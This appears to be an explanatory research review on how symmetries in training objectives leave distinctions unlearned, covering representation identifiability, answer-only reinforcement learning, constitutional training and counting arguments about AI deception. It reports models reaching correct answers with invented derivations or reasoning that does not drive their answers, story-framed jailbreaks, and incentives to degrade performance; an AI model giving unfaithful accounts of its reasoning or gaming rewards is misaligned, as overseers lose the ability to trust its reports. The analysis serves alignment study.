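To predict whether training will respond to a distinction, developers can measure how much ignoring it raises the average loss on the actual training data. This increase is the share of examples in which the distinction matters, multiplied by the average increase in loss on those examples. In the two-feature model with exceptions, ignoring the difference between the features adds 0.5 to the loss on one example per thousand, or 0.0005 to the average loss. A model will therefore not necessarily learn from a few counterexamples in its data set.

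To estimate how much a distinction affects a large model's loss, developers could train two small models, one on the ordinary data and one on data without the distinction, such as shuffled captions, and compare their losses. Training the second model separately matters because a model trained only on ordinary captions may do badly on shuffled ones simply from unfamiliarity. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would show whether the gap is larger than the variation between runs.

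The curvature of the loss gives a rough estimate of how long learning will take. Near the minimum, gradient descent halves an error in about log 2/(ηH) steps, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature in the direction of the error. This is about 3,500 steps for the two-feature model and about 1.1 billion for Cai and Shi's sequences with 31 values always visible. Other optimisers, such as Adam, can behave differently.

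Developers can make a neglected distinction affect the loss more by adding examples that depend on it, such as hard negatives or heavily masked inputs, but the other examples still affect training. *Concrete Jungle* (Im, Madhwal and Gupta, 2026) finds that easily distinguished pairs dominate the gradient in contrastive training, and changes the loss to counter this. It also finds that negatives provide a stronger signal when the altered words refer to concrete things. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) instead adds a second loss that matches individual noun phrases to the relevant parts of an image, before the encoder compresses the image into a single code. This improves performance on standard tests of binding without hard negatives, but modestly reduces performance on image classification.

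## What next-token prediction fixes inside a language model

A language model's loss depends on its activations only through its predictions. Two models that give every token the same probability after every text have the same loss on any data, even if their activations are very different. Researchers who interpret activations therefore need to know which properties of the activations the predictions determine.

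### The free linear map

In its last layer, a language model turns a text x into a vector f(x), the final representation. Each token y in the vocabulary has its own vector g(y), called its unembedding. The probability that the model gives to y as the next token is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Take any invertible matrix A, replace f(x) with Af(x), and replace g(y) with (A⁻¹)ᵀg(y), where ᵀ denotes the transpose. The two matrices cancel in the dot product:

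(Af(x)) · ((A⁻¹)ᵀg(y)) = f(x)·g(y).

Every probability stays the same, so this change is a symmetry of the loss whatever the data.

For example, let A add a vector's second coordinate to its first. Then (A⁻¹)ᵀ subtracts the first coordinate from the second.

| Vector | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| f for text 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| f for text 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| g for "yes" | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
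| g for "no" | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| g for "maybe" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In both versions, the probability of "yes" is 79 per cent after text 1 and 11 per cent after text 2. But the angle between the two representations falls from 90 to 45 degrees. If A added ten times the second coordinate, the angle would be about 6 degrees. If A subtracted that amount, the angle would be about 174 degrees.

Adding the same vector to every unembedding also leaves the predictions unchanged, because it shifts all the scores for a text by the same amount. This shift is like the constant c(x) in reward models, so the theorems below use differences between unembeddings, which it doesn't affect.

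### When the linear map is the only freedom

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives a condition under which next-token prediction fixes the final representation up to a linear transformation. For a representation with M dimensions, this diversity condition requires M pairs of tokens whose unembedding differences are linearly independent, which takes at least M + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so it could easily meet the condition.

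The proof compares the probabilities of two tokens, a and b:

log(p(a | x) / p(b | x)) = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x).

If two models make the same predictions, the left-hand side is the same in both for every pair. Let the rows of L₁ and L₂ be the M unembedding differences in each model. Then L₁f₁(x) = L₂f₂(x) for every text x. Since L₁ is invertible, f₁(x) = L₁⁻¹L₂f₂(x), so one representation is a linear transformation of the other.

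*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. Suppose f(x) has three coordinates and the third coordinate of every unembedding is 0. Then the third coordinate of f(x) has no effect on the predictions, so it can be any function of the text.

In general, let F be the space spanned by a model's representations and G the space spanned by its unembedding differences. Projecting G onto F gives the subspace of F that affects the predictions. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when compatible invertible linear maps link the components of their representations in each model's subspace and the corresponding components of their unembeddings. The subspace has the same number of dimensions in every model that makes those predictions.

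### Linear properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Researchers often find that a language model represents some property of a text linearly. Marconato and colleagues define one such case using a question q added to a text s, such as "Is the text written in English?" The model represents q linearly if, for every s, the part of f(s followed by q) that is relevant to the answer equals

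B·f(s) + b,

where the matrix B and the vector b depend only on the question. A linear probe on f(s) can then give the model's relative probabilities for "yes" and "no" before anyone asks the question.

They prove that if this relation involves only the parts of the representation that affect predictions, it holds in every model with the same predictions or in none. This follows because a linear map followed by another is still linear. If the relation involves other parts, a model with the same predictions can lack it.

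A similar result covers parallel directions, such as the difference between "easy" and "easiest" and the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the subspace that affects predictions, these differences are parallel exactly when some constant β satisfies

log(p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)) = β · log(p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s))

for every text s. If β = 1, "luckiest" must be ten times as likely as "lucky" whenever "easiest" is ten times as likely as "easy". Exact parallelism is therefore a demanding claim about predictions, and real models probably satisfy it only roughly.

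Outside that subspace, the objective does not keep directions parallel. Large arbitrary components there would dominate plots from principal component analysis, which show the directions of greatest variance. Yet Marconato and colleagues note that such plots of real models often show parallel differences. They suggest that either these models meet the diversity condition or training favours solutions with little arbitrary variation. Their theorem explains why equivalent models share linear properties, but not why any model has them.

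### Changes to the weights that preserve the function

These theorems concern only the final representation. Hidden layers also have the symmetries, such as reordering units, that can trap training in collapsed states. With the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with 0, the rescaling symmetry applies to whole units, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output.

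Attention layers have more freedom. An attention head compares tokens through the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* explains that multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products unchanged, just as with f and g. The individual numbers in a query vector therefore have no fixed meaning. Many current models rotate queries and keys to encode position, so fewer matrices work in those models.

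*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows how weight symmetries affect comparisons between representations. It studies networks with one hidden layer and describes the geometry of their representations with a similarity matrix, which holds the dot product of the hidden activations for each pair of inputs. Each hidden unit adds one term, v·vᵀ, to this matrix, where v lists the unit's activations on all the inputs.

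A broad class of weight symmetries acts on the hidden layer in only three ways, by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. For ReLU networks, the similarity matrix therefore splits into two sums:

Σ γᵢ·fᵢfᵢᵀ + Σ δⱼ·uⱼuⱼᵀ.

The first sum is the essential part. Its features fᵢ belong to groups of units that make a net nonlinear contribution to the output, and every equivalent network must have at least one feature from each group. The second sum is the auxiliary part, which comes from units that could be removed or replaced. The weights γᵢ and δⱼ can take any positive values without changing the function.

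For instance, suppose the only hidden unit has activations 1, 1 and 0 on inputs A, B and C. The dot product of A with B is 1, and the dot product of A with C is 0. Now add a unit with activations 3, 0 and 3 and an outgoing weight of 0. This doesn't change the output, but it raises the dot product of A with C to 9, so A now appears much more similar to C than to B.

Theiss and colleagues show that two networks can compute the same function and have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices, or compute different functions and have highly correlated ones. Wider networks allow more variation in the similarity matrix. With 100 linearly independent inputs, at most 4,949 extra units are needed to bring its correlation with any chosen similarity matrix as close as one likes to 1 or −1.

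Choosing the smallest weights can remove this freedom. Theiss and colleagues give a condition under which the networks with the lowest sum of squared weights, among those that compute the same function, have no auxiliary part and weight each essential group by its contribution to the output. If a further condition also holds, the similarity matrix is unique. Weight decay favours small weights, so it may partly explain why separately trained networks often have similar geometry. Theiss and colleagues do not extend the results to deep networks or claim that their symmetries include every way to preserve a function.

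### Which measurements are meaningful

A measurement can support a claim about what next-token prediction requires only if it gives the same result for all models that make the same predictions. The table applies this test to the final representation of models that meet the diversity condition.

| Measurement | Do the predictions determine it? |
|---|---|
| Dot product of a representation with an unembedding difference | Yes, it is the log ratio of two token probabilities |
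| Best accuracy of a linear probe with no weight penalty | Yes |
| Number of dimensions that affect predictions | Yes |
| Angles, distances and lengths of representations | No |
| Principal components and nearest neighbours | No |
| Activation of one coordinate | No |

The measurements marked "no" can still describe a particular trained model accurately. For example, the cosine similarities that Halvagal and colleagues measured in maze-solving networks show what training produced, but networks with equally accurate outputs could have different similarities.

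A linear probe of a hidden layer may succeed by reading an auxiliary unit that has no effect on the output. Removing a unit and measuring how the predictions change is a better test of whether the network uses it, but this can also mislead. Theiss and colleagues describe groups of units whose contributions cancel, so removing one unit changes the output even though removing the whole group would not.

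### Similar predictions with different representations

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so it matters whether nearly equal predictions imply nearly equivalent representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar representations. They construct pairs of models that agree on the most likely label for every input but rank the unlikely labels differently. Lengthening the unembeddings gives the top label almost all the probability, so the divergence approaches zero while the representations stay as different as before.

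They measured similarity by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one representation is a linear transformation of the other. In simulations, lengthening the unembeddings from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation never rose above 0.001.

They also found that image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 learned different representations in different runs. In one run, the representations of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in another, between those of automobiles and horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. Models with similar losses can therefore have different representations, but this isn't an example of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1. The representations had only two dimensions, which limits how ten classes can be arranged. On a simpler task,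 wider networks learned more similar representations.

Closeness in other measures does guarantee similarity. The 2025 paper gives one based on how log-probabilities vary, but its bound says nothing about the CIFAR-10 models because their predictions are too far apart. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler one. A logit is the score f(x)·g(y) before the model turns scores into probabilities. Let d² be the average squared distance between two models' logit vectors, after subtracting each vector's mean. Then

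mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m·μ),

where m is the number of dimensions and μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the least variable of the m directions they can span. Unlike KL divergence, d² counts an error on an unlikely token as much as one on a likely token.

KL divergence limits d² only if every token's probability is at least some τ:

d² ≤ (4·(log τ)² / τ) · KL.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00002. Even at that value, a KL divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that d² is below about 23,000, which barely constrains the representations.

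Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference by distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's predictions. They used synthetic pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. The teacher learned both class and attribute. They then tested whether linear probes could read the attribute from each model's representation.

| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Correlation with teacher |
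|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | n/a |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The first student classified birds slightly better than its teacher but kept almost no linearly readable information about the attribute (chance accuracy is 3 per cent). The students trained on logits also ended closer to the teacher in KL divergence. The first student had therefore not reached the minimum of its own objective, where its representation would have matched the teacher's up to a linear map. This fits the account of near-symmetries, because the loss gave unlikely labels too little weight for the student to learn them well. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested language models, and warn that copying the teacher's logits could also copy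 noise in its unlikely labels.

### States that differ only in later predictions

Two texts can have the same distribution for the next token but different distributions for the tokens after it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sequence that repeats three steps: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where the sequence began can use the bits seen so far to estimate the probability that each step comes next. These probabilities form the observer's belief state.

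| Bits seen | What may come next | Next bit is 0 | Bit after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | The random bit | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 50% | 25% |

A model that treated "01" and "10" alike would predict the next bit just as well but would do worse on the one after it. The training loss includes every position, so exchanging these two states is not a symmetry of the whole objective.

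Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences with known hidden states and used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the activations. In one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal. The regression recovered this pattern from the final layer, and the fit improved during training.

The second process produces two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-bit probabilities. The activations of all the layers together represented these states well, but no single layer did, including the final one. Distances between the recovered states closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

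The theorem of Roeder and colleagues helps explain where such information can remain. If a model meets the diversity condition, two texts with identical next-token distributions must have the same final representation, because any difference between the representations would change the probability of some token. Information needed only for later tokens must therefore be in earlier layers. The theorem did not force this outcome in the exclusive-or experiment, since two tokens are too few to meet the diversity condition. But in a large language model, a probe of only the final representation could miss distinctions that the model uses to predict later tokens.

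Next-token prediction does not require a transformer to store belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the exclusive-or task without storing them that way. A transformer can also reread earlier tokens, so it does not have to carry a complete belief state from one position to the next, as a recurrent network must. The experiments used at most five hidden states and three tokens. For natural language, the belief state would have more dimensions than the network's activations, so the model could store only a compressed version.

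### Recovering human concepts

Some recent work makes a stronger claim, that next-token training recovers the concepts behind a text. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, describe concepts as discrete latent variables z₁, z₂ and so on, such as topic, tense and sentiment. They conclude that

f(x) ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the log-probability of every value of every concept, given the text. Their argument has five premises:

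1. The concepts generate both the text and the next token, and once they are known, the text gives no further information about the next token.
2. The model's predictions are optimal.
3. The model meets the diversity condition.
4. The text determines the concepts almost completely.
5. For any two tokens, the distributions of concepts given each token are nearly the same.

The third premise is plausible for large vocabularies. The second is a standard idealisation, though the results on KL divergence show that nearly optimal predictions may not be enough. The first is harder to satisfy with concepts that people would recognise. For example, if a story introduces a character with an invented name, that name becomes more likely later in the story, so the name must count as a concept, and so must every other detail that affects the next word.

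The fourth premise is reasonable for the language of a long document but not for the topic of a text that has just begun. Where it holds, the log-probabilities of the wrong concept values are very large negative numbers, and the loss barely constrains their exact size.

The fifth premise conflicts with the purpose of the theorem. It requires the total variation distance between the two distributions to shrink faster than 1/|log(1 − e^(−H))|, where H is the remaining uncertainty about the concepts given the text. For H = 0.01, this expression is about 0.22, so the distance should be well below that. But "grazie" and "thanks" almost always indicate different languages, which puts the distance close to 1.

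In the limit, the premise implies that tokens carry no information about concepts. The text would then be useless for predicting the next token, because by the first premise it affects that token only through the concepts. Liu and colleagues defend the premise by arguing that each token involves few concepts and each concept involves many tokens. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, makes a similar assumption. The approximation could still work reasonably well far from the limit, but the theorem does not quantify how well.

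Even if all five premises hold, the formula gives only a mixture of concepts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of concepts could produce the same representations, especially if there are more concepts than dimensions. To choose among these sets, they assume that only a few concepts are active in any text. This assumption doesn't follow from next-token prediction, and it plays the same role as the assumption of non-Gaussian factors in independent component analysis.

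They report that their method extracts concepts from Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models better than sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding interpretable features. This is evidence that the method is useful, but it does not test the premises. The all-or-none theorem needs fewer assumptions but supports only a narrower claim, about which linear properties equivalent models share.

### Predicting the next hidden state

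Some newer systems compute several steps on a hidden state without producing a token at each step. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) compares three quantities for these systems: the next-token loss, the error in predicting the next hidden state from the true current one, and the error after several steps of predicting from the model's own predicted states. A low value of one does not guarantee a low value of another.

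A model that gives every text the same hidden state can predict the next state perfectly, but its token predictions can do no better than using each token's overall frequency. An objective that scores only hidden-state prediction therefore does not penalise a model for erasing every distinction between texts, though something else in training may prevent this.

The reverse failure occurs in a part of the hidden state that the unembeddings don't use. If this part changes randomly, with an average squared change of ρ per step, its error after H steps is H·ρ, but the token predictions can still be optimal. In Hong's construction, the drift does no harm because it never reaches the part that determines the tokens, but it would matter if later layers used the drifting part.

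The total error stays bounded if each step shrinks differences between states by at least a fixed proportion. In Hong's example, each state is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise with variance 1. The expected squared error is 1 after one step, 4.29 after eight and 5.08 after sixteen, and it never exceeds about 5.26. These results are theoretical, and Hong did not measure the errors in a trained language model.

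Hong requires the hidden state to contain only what is needed to predict the next token, which is a weaker requirement than the one in the belief-state experiments. In the repeating sequence, a state that recorded only the next-bit probabilities would be identical after "01" and "10". A model could still predict the following bit correctly if it could reread the sequence, but not from that state alone.

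## Applying the analysis to a language-model training pipeline

Developers usually train a language model on several objectives in turn. Next-token prediction comes first, followed by imitation of example answers and then reinforcement learning. They can examine each stage by taking one distinction at a time:

1. Choose a distinction, such as valid and invalid reasoning.
2. Write down the transformation that swaps its two sides.
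3. Check from the formula whether the swap changes the objective.
4. Search the training data for cases that separate the two sides, and estimate how much they add to the loss.
5. List whatever else could favour one side, such as the starting weights, the architecture or a penalty.
6. Predict the outcome. If nothing favours either side, different runs should settle it differently. If something does, most runs should end on that side, whether or not it is the right one.
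7. Test trained models on cases that separate the two sides.

Step 5 corresponds to the third premise of the prediction argument, and it is again the hardest to complete.

### Rewarding only the final answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, which a program checks. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If q is the question, t the reasoning and y the answer, then

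r(q, t, y) = r(q, t′, y)

for any other reasoning t′. Replacing a valid argument with an invalid one leaves the reward of a finished response unchanged. No training question can separate the two, because the program never reads t.

However, training raises the average reward of the responses the model writes, and the model writes its answer after its reasoning. If invalid reasoning leads to more wrong answers, switching from valid to invalid reasoning lowers the average reward. The switch is an exact symmetry of the objective only where the model is right equally often with both kinds of reasoning.

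In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) base a theorem on this difference. Let α be the probability of a correct answer after valid reasoning, β the probability after invalid reasoning, and p the share of responses with valid reasoning. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. The expected reward is (1 − p)(α − β) above this average for valid reasoning and p(α − β) below it for invalid reasoning. They study GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They conclude that valid reasoning becomes steadily more common if α exceeds β and the groups are large.

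The theorem treats all invalid reasoning as one kind. Suppose instead that the model sometimes recalls an answer and invents a derivation for it.

| Reasoning | Share of responses | Correct answers | Reward relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 20% | 90% | +0.485 |
| Recalled answer, invented derivation | 10% | 95% | +0.535 |
| Other invalid reasoning | 70% | 20% | −0.215 |

Invalid reasoning as a whole reaches the right answer only 29 per cent of the time, so the theorem's assumption holds. But recalled answers receive the highest reward, so training favours them even over valid reasoning.

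Some developers also penalise the model for diverging from its starting version. Unlike the reward, this penalty depends on the text of the reasoning, so it favours the kind of reasoning that version writes.

The analysis therefore predicts that the quality of the model's reasoning should depend mainly on the starting model when it can find the answer without reasoning. When the answer depends on the reasoning, training should make the reasoning more valid, but shortcuts that reliably produce correct answers should remain.

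### Invalid reasoning behind correct answers

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on the final answers to maths questions. They used a smaller model to judge the reasoning in both models' responses. On competition problems from 2024 and 2025, the trained version was more likely to produce at least one response with both valid reasoning and a correct answer, whether each model had one attempt or 1,024. The gain was less apparent on two easier sets of problems, and there was none on a set that included many physics questions.

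They also repeated the training and tracked its progress. The share of correct answers that had valid reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. Both observations fit the second prediction.

Recalled answers probably account for some of these flaws. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a small Qwen3 model trained on final answers. In what the paper calls a miracle step, a derivation that is leading nowhere suddenly produces the right result. When the model had to answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83 per cent of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, and for 63 per cent of those whose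 solutions had other flaws.

Flawed reasoning persists in newer models. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of language models examine 1,920 solutions by the open-weight model Nemotron-3-Super to competition problems from 2026. The panel found defects in 505 of the 1,536 solutions with correct answers, or about a third. It counted an average of 0.17 fatal defects per solution when the answer was correct and 2.31 when it was wrong. Some of the panel's judgements will be mistaken.

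A high rate of flawed reasoning does not by itself show that the reward caused it, though. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 per cent of the correct answers from three small models. One of them, Mistral-7B, dates from 2023, before answer-only reward became common. Measuring the rate before and after training gives better evidence of the reward's effect.

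### Whether the model uses its reasoning

A model's reasoning can be valid and still have no influence on its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on the final answers to 40 kinds of puzzle and maths problem, and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after training.

- Causal importance is the effect of cutting the reasoning short. They stopped it at each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. A value of 0 means that the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason.
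- Sufficiency is whether the reasoning is enough to determine an answer. They removed the stated answer and asked another model to solve the problem from the reasoning, with and without the question. The reasoning is sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. The values before training partly predicted the values afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.62. This supports the first prediction, that the starting model influences the outcome where the reward does not.

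Yu and colleagues then trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, these models were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the ones that reasoned. On tasks where either measure had ended high, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. The reasoning therefore lost its influence mainly on tasks where it did not improve accuracy, which is where the symmetry is closest to exact. The symmetry explains why the reward did not prevent causal importance and sufficiency from falling, but not why they fell.

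*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested faithfulness by planting flawed reasoning at the start of a model's own reasoning and letting the model continue. A result counted as faithful only if the planted reasoning changed the model's position and the model never switched position without explaining why. Across 12 open-weight models, 49.7 per cent of results were unfaithful. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the faithful share from 60 to 46 per cent for MiMo-7B and from 61 to 51 per cent for Olmo-3-7B. But reinforcement learning applied directly to the MiMo base model left the share at 59 per cent, so the effect depends on the earlier training stages.

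A model that openly rejects the planted flaw and returns to its original answer also fails this test. Some of the decline could therefore come from models becoming more resistant to planted errors, although unexplained changes of position were the most common failure overall. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness also generally fell when models that process images and text were trained with reinforcement learning.

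### Rewards that depend on the reasoning

Developers can break the symmetry by training on something that changes when the reasoning changes. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks where both of their measures had ended near zero. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 64 examples of a stronger model's reasoning, without the final answers. Causal importance then ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward generally improved both, with little effect on accuracy.

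Mang and colleagues instead scored each solution against a rubric written for that problem. This reduced miracle steps by 71 per cent. The share of 2024 competition problems that the model solved with valid reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent.

However, a new reward has its own symmetries. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes a reward for logic problems that also checks formal proofs. If the model reaches the right verdict but its proof fails, it loses the rewards for the proof and for consistency. But the program does not check every sentence of the reasoning, so a false sentence that leaves the verdicts and proofs unchanged does not lower the reward. In the experiments with images and text, rewarding only correct answers with consistent reasoning helped preserve consistency, but training could still collapse onto shortcuts.

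### Training on written principles

Some developers train models to follow written principles, often with another model judging which responses comply. Suppose one principle is "Do not help with crimes". The model could learn to refuse to help with anything illegal, or instead with anything that would hurt other people.

| Request | Against the law | Hurts others |
|---|---|---|
| Forge a cheque | Yes | Yes |
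| Plan a birthday party | No | No |
| Share a news article that the government has banned | Yes | No |
| Spread a cruel but legal rumour | No | Yes |

If training includes only requests like the first two, swapping the two readings doesn't change the loss, however many such requests there are. The same was true of the honest reporter and the evaluation simulator, which agreed until the wind gauge jammed.

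The next step is to look for anything else that could favour one reading. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that most current alignment methods, including training on written principles, work by changing the data that the model effectively learns from. On that view, if a judge labels requests like the last two, the model would learn the judge's reading, so developers should first check how the judge handles them. If no such requests occur, which reading the model learns depends on what it has already learned about words such as "crime".

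The analysis predicts that models built on different base models will agree on the first two requests but may disagree on the others. It does not show which reading any of them will adopt.

### Variation between training runs

If nothing settles a distinction, separately trained models should differ on it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, accuracy ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. It ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

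All 100 copies came from the same pretrained network. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they differed only in the starting weights of their new output layers and in the random batching of the training examples. The paper also cites Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that used word order and those that largely ignored it lie in separate basins of the loss. Unlike the solutions of the two-feature model, the copies do not all lie on one connected line.

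Differences between runs can also come from the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two BERT sizes on another language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on the full distribution of questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation came from real differences between runs. The 66-point gap in McCoy and colleagues' experiment is too wide to come from the choice of questions.

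Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because a shared bias can make runs agree on a distinction that the data don't determine. For example, all runs of the two-feature model agree if they start from the same weights. Similarly, any strong preference already in the pretrained BERT could appear in all 100 copies.

Repeating pretraining with new seeds can reveal some of these preferences, as it did for Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models. Comparing different base models can reveal others, such as the inherited preference for agency or communion words. Neither method would reveal a bias common to all current architectures and training texts.

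A more direct test is to train one copy of the model further towards one side of the distinction and another copy towards the other, as Reizinger and colleagues did with their strings of a's and b's. If both copies still reach the same loss on the original data, those data did not settle the distinction, even if ordinary training runs always end up on the same side.

### The counting objection

Training may not find a bad solution even if that solution fits the training data. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make this point in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) against the argument that AI systems will probably learn to deceive their developers because more of the goals that fit the training would lead to deception than to honesty. They reply that similar counting would wrongly predict that neural networks cannot generalise, since far more functions fit the training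 data and fail on new data than succeed on both.

One answer is to weight the solutions instead of counting each one equally. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe how this works in Bayesian inference, which gives each setting of the weights a probability according to its prior probability and its fit to the data. For two regions of weight space, U and V, and n training examples,

log(odds of U over V) ≈ n(ℓ_V − ℓ_U) + (λ_V − λ_U) · log n,

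where ℓ is the average loss at the best point in a region and λ measures the complexity of the solution there. If both fit equally well, the simpler one wins. With 10,000 examples and a difference in λ of 1, the odds in its favour are about 10,000 to 1, ignoring smaller terms.

A simpler solution can win even if its loss is slightly higher. If its loss is 0.001 higher and its λ is 5 lower, it wins until there are about 55,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simpler solution may be the one developers did not want. It could equally be the intended one, and the formula can't be used to tell which. The formula describes Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently.

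The comparison with generalisation also has a limit. More data would rule out functions that fit the training data but fail on new data of the same kind, whereas the members of an equivalence class all succeed on such data. The success of neural networks on ordinary test sets is therefore little help in deciding between members of the class.

Belrose and Pope's objection still holds, so developers can't assign a probability to a bad outcome merely because many bad solutions exist. A symmetry supports a definite probability only when the whole learner shares it, as in the letter task. Otherwise, developers have to measure the learner's bias. McCoy and colleagues' runs show that real training can end on either side of a distinction, but they don't show how often this happens for other distinctions.

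### Obstacles at scale

Searching the training data for separating cases requires access to it, which outsiders rarely have. Wen and colleagues did not know what was in Qwen2.5-32B's training data, so when it could already solve the easier maths problems, they could not tell whether it had worked out the solutions or remembered them.

Training in several stages adds a second difficulty, because each stage supplies the starting weights for the next. Fine-tuning may already have settled a distinction that reinforcement learning leaves open, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment with 64 examples. A later stage can also weaken what an earlier one taught. Developers therefore need to repeat the procedure for each stage and test the model between stages.

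The search can take a lot of work. Ruling out every alternative is hard in the worst case even for rules written as formulas, and the objectives of language models include learned judges that have no short formula. Checking a single distinction takes much less work. Developers can edit responses on one side of it, score them again and see whether the reward changes, though this does not show how the edit would affect training as a whole.

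Someone has to think of a distinction before anyone can check it, and *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) automates part of that search. The method takes copies of a model saved at different points in training and finds the prompts on which the current list of objectives predicts the reward worst. A language model reads the responses to those prompts and proposes further objectives in plain words. The method keeps the one that most improves the prediction, provided that other models can score it consistently and that it changes predictably over training. With popular open-source reward models, the resulting lists captured more than 90 per cent of the reward's behaviour. In one case, the method revealed that training was making a model more likely to discuss illegal acts.

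A symmetry concerns distinctions that have no effect on the reward. This method will never list them, because they cannot improve its prediction of the reward. Developers could instead look for behaviour that changes during training but does not help predict the reward, though they would still miss behaviour that appears only on prompts they did not try.

### Adding an invariance on purpose

Developers can also introduce a symmetry deliberately, to train a model to treat certain cases alike. The forum post *Moral gauge theory* suggests basing rewards on judgements that stay the same when one moral framework replaces another, and rejecting rewards that lack such an invariance. The post describes the idea as speculative and leaves open which symmetry to use and how to implement it.

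A model may refuse a harmful request in plain words but comply when a user puts it in a story. To address this, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, group different versions of the same problem and train the model to do equally well on all of them. Some versions, such as multiple-choice questions, have answers that a program can check. Others are open-ended, and another model has to judge the answers.

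An obvious way to do this is to penalise differences in performance. Let R₁ be the average loss on the checkable version and R₂ the average loss on the open-ended one, where the loss is the negative of the reward. The symmetric objective is

(R₁ + R₂)/2 + k · (R₁ − R₂)²/4,

where k is the strength of the penalty. Suppose R₁ = 0.1 and R₂ = 0.5. The penalty falls if R₂ improves, but it falls just as fast if R₁ gets worse. The slope of the whole objective in R₁ is 0.5 − 0.2k, so once k exceeds 2.5, making the model worse at the checkable version lowers the objective. This route is especially tempting when the open-ended version is hard to improve.

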